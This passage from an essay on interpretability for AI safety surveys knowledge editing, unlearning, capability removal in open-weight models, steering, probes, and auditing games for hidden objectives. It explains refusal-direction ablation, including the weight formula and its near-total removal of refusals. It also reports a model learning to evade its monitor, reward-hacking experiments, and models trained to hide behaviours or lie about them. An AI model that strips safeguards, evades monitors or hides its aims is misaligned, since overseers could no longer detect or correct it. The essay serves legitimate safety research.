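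They then used an editing method called ROME to make the model give a false answer, trying nine layers for each fact. Edits did not succeed most at the layers that tracing picks out, although they should if facts are easiest to change where they are stored. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between tracing and success was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

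Edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. This is less surprising given that a transformer's layers add their outputs together. If a late layer normally adds 5 points to the score for "Seattle", an edit to an early layer that adds 10 points to "London" will outweigh it, even though the late layer still holds the original fact.

Researchers often try to confirm that they have found the right part by changing it and watching the behaviour change, but Hase and colleagues point out that changing many other parts may have the same effect. The experiment therefore shows that the part can control the answer, but not that it normally supplies it.

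The location of an edit could matter more for removing a fact than for overwriting it, since a fact that is still stored somewhere may come back. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the components that look up a fact from those that later extract it for the answer. Causal tracing tends to select the extraction components, which may explain why edits based on it are easy to undo.

Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so in *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models in which they knew the location. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the email addresses, phone numbers and other personal details of fictional people from an existing dataset, and let these details change only chosen weights. They then used existing unlearning methods to try to remove the details of some of these people, and checked which weights the methods changed.

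The precision score is the probability that a method changes a random weight that stores the details more than a random weight that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, even though it suppressed the addresses well. A simple method that was given the location of the correct weights scored 0.915. After retraining on other people's details, the model edited with this simple method also leaked the fewest of the addresses that were supposed to have been removed. For details made of digits, however, the best existing method resisted retraining equally well without being given the location.

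Knowing the location can help, but it isn't always enough. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) reports another controlled experiment in which researchers identified the location accurately but still couldn't predict which intervention would work better. The best choice of weights depended on the unlearning method and the kind of information.

### Removing a skill from a finished model

*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) asks whether any of this is good enough for a model whose weights anyone can download. An attacker can retrain such a model or edit it directly, so a refusal offers little protection if the model still has the knowledge. In place of dangerous knowledge, the paper uses harmless examples, such as the names of film directors and the ability to program in Perl.

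Two of the four localisation methods they tested were forms of parameter decomposition, which divides a network's weights into small pieces. In a 67-million-parameter model, they used the method Bushnaq and colleagues had developed on that same model, adding an incentive to find pieces they could delete cleanly. They tried six settings on 34 facts. Weak deletions left the facts in place, while stronger ones damaged neighbouring facts or performance on general text. In Qwen3-1.7B, they used Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted version. Deleting the pieces it found lowered accuracy on film directors from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it began to damage other facts about films. An untargeted method lowered accuracy by about 70 points, but they didn't check how much else it damaged in the process.

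A third method edited features from a sparse autoencoder. The edited models resisted retraining, but so did several models in which the researchers had applied the same edit to random features. Without that comparison, they might have attributed an effect of the editing procedure to the localisation. The fourth method reset the entries for particular names in the table that turns tokens into activations. The model's recall of the related facts fell to 6%, but transplanting adapted entries from similar models restored it to 77–82%. The transplanted entries carry facts of their own, so the test doesn't show how much knowledge had survived deeper in the network. The method also needs a dedicated token for each name, and only one of the 307 tokens the researchers checked in Qwen3 qualified.

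When Proud and Fram made untargeted edits to all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B to remove Perl, the share of problems it solved fell from 46% to 11% in six training steps, so it was hard to stop at the right moment. Editing a single layer was gentler and let them stop cleanly in all five runs, but eight examples of Perl then restored at least half of what each model had lost.

A model may still recognise a fact it seems to have forgotten. After the deepest edits to remove geography, two models often failed to rank the right completion first. But when the researchers asked whether each possible answer was correct, the models always gave the right answer the highest probability of "yes". An evaluation that only ranked completions would have found partial removal even though the knowledge was still accessible.

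Researchers can also test the wrong set of weights. Developers usually train weights at high precision but often release them at lower precision, which rounds away changes smaller than about 0.2–0.4% of a weight. In the weakest of Proud and Fram's attacks, rounding removed about 82% of the recovered Perl skill. A test of the training weights may therefore not describe the model people use. Rounding isn't a defence, though, because stronger attacks survived it.

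They conclude that unlearning after training "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today." The largest model they tested had 8 billion parameters, and all the targets were harmless, so real dangerous skills could be easier or harder to remove. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) is more encouraging about finding skills. It reports removing particular abilities by ablating a few attention heads, but it damages the model to locate the ability and doesn't aim to remove it reliably. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that repeated edits can also undo earlier ones and weaken safety-related behaviour, even when each edit looks successful by itself.

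### Steering and monitoring with a direction

Some interventions need only a direction in a model's activations. To steer a model, researchers often average its activations over examples with some behaviour, subtract the average over examples without it, and add or remove the resulting direction. Refusal is the best-known case. If r is a direction of length 1 that carries refusal, and W is the matrix through which a component writes to the residual stream, an attacker can replace W with

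W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W.

The component then writes nothing along r. If r is (1, 0), for example, an output of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

This works alarmingly well even when the attacker doesn't know how the model decides to refuse. Proud and Fram attacked five models whose training included a decoy direction to mislead such attackers. The models refused at least 98.6% of the test questions before the attack and at most 3.1% afterwards. Other models learned during training to refuse even while the researchers removed the refusal direction. These kept refusing at least 89% of the time under the same kind of attack, but the protection didn't carry over to ordinary retraining, which broke them in eight steps.

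Developers who steer for safety face the same problem in reverse, because a direction is an average over the examples they used. Suppose that English requests for malware move a model's activations along (1, 0) and French ones along (0, 1). Steering against (1, 0) will appear to work when tested in English but have no effect in French. The calculation still runs normally, so the developer gets no warning of the failure. In the reward-hacking experiment, Ward and colleagues added a "cheating" direction during training and removed it afterwards, so that the model wouldn't need to learn to cheat. This reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and the model solved fewer problems than with routing.

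A probe uses a direction to read activations instead of changing them. It calculates a weighted sum of the activations h, such as s = w·h + b, and raises an alarm if s is high enough. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples to set w and b. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding too much from finding information in a network, since a probe can detect something the network never uses.

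A probe can also learn the wrong thing from its examples. Suppose the shop wants an alarm for refunds that its planner is about to approve too late. In its recorded examples, 95% of the late approvals involve electronics, and the correct decisions involve clothes. A probe that detects only electronics will catch 95% of the late approvals in the records and do equally well on fresh examples like them, but it will miss every late refund for a coat. The shop can't distinguish the probe's low score for the coat from its low score for a correct decision. To discover the mistake, somebody has to suspect the link between lateness and electronics and test the probe on inputs that break it.

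Training can make a monitor that works at first stop working. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model learned to avoid the one trick its monitor could recognise, though that monitor read the model's outputs, not its activations. Grosse proposed watching for dangerous features on the assumption that developers would never train against them, and this result is a good reason to avoid such training.

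### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers use auditing games to test whether looking inside a model helps people predict what it will do. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other teams try to find it. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes an early game in which several teams found the flaw, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the teams that used the tools would have failed without them.

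*AuditBench* (2026) measured how often an AI agent identified a model's hidden behaviour when given different tools. For models that were taught the behaviour through synthetic documents and then trained not to confess it, tools that read internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models that learned from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. The most effective tools helped the agent question the model better, without reading its internals.

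Questioning a model may have an unfair advantage over inspecting its internals if the model is willing to answer. *Pando* (2026) therefore trained models to make decisions by hidden rules and to explain those decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all. An agent saw ten decisions and had to predict new ones. When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as every method of inspecting its internals. This is a strong reason to ask first, but it gives little reassurance about models that lie, so tools for reading internals need to be shown to help with models that give false explanations or none.

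Some of the most successful tools are themselves opaque. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In tests on models that kept secrets, an oracle beat every earlier method that examined the model's internals, sometimes by a modest margin, such as 59% to 52%. It also matched or beat the best method that didn't use internals on two of the three tasks. In that method, the researchers began a sentence such as "The secret is" as if the user were writing it, and let the model finish it. Since nobody can explain how the oracle reaches its answers, an auditor has to judge it by its record.

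That record comes from deliberately planted flaws. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that researchers usually plant them with narrow extra training, that results can vary a lot depending on how they do it, and that nobody knows whether the benefits carry over to flaws that arise naturally. Explanations of harmless behaviour can similarly fail on new inputs, as many of Drori's pruned circuits for pronouns did.

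### The pragmatic view and the ambitious view

Barez and colleagues distinguish a pragmatic approach to interpretability, which judges methods by how much they help with specific safety tasks, from an ambitious one, which aims to understand the mechanism completely. Supporters of either approach can accept all the results above, but they disagree about what to do next.

For the pragmatist, the gain from 40.2% to 46.9% is worth having if it takes little effort, and a method that can't beat a simple baseline isn't worth much, however interesting. Perhaps the best argument for this view is that a mediocre safeguard can be very useful if it fails in different cases from the others. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's outputs misses 10% of harmful actions. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that copies of a model tend to fail together, so a second copy of the same monitor would add little. A probe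 that misses 30% is worse by itself, but if its failures are independent of the monitor's, adding it would reduce the misses to 3%. A probe and a monitor that reads outputs plausibly fail for different reasons, though someone has to measure the overlap, and an attacker may find an input that defeats both. Amodei, who holds the ambitious view, also grants that progress "is not an all-or-nothing matter" and that each advance helps to diagnose problems.

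Amodei still wants something like a brain scan for AI models, with a high chance of finding a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. The strongest reason is that pragmatists can only measure success on tasks where somebody already knows the answer. They can count how many planted flaws a tool finds, but not how many natural ones it misses. If a model hid its aims well, its developers would have no record of failures to learn from, and they might keep improving their scores on planted flaws without getting any better at finding the real one. Waiting for natural examples is not acceptable either when the first mistake could be catastrophic.

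This seems right about the limits of measurement, but it doesn't show that complete understanding is within reach. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. He would bet on reliable "brain scans" of AI models within five to ten years, but he thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. If both estimates are right, developers will have to make some of their most important decisions with only partial knowledge of their models.

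Researchers could narrow the disagreement by testing tools on flaws that nobody planted. When a developer learns from an incident or a user's complaint that a model has been misbehaving, auditors who haven't heard about it could examine the same model, some with access to its internals and some without. A few dozen such cases would give better evidence than a much larger number of planted flaws, although they would still leave out misbehaviour that nobody has discovered.
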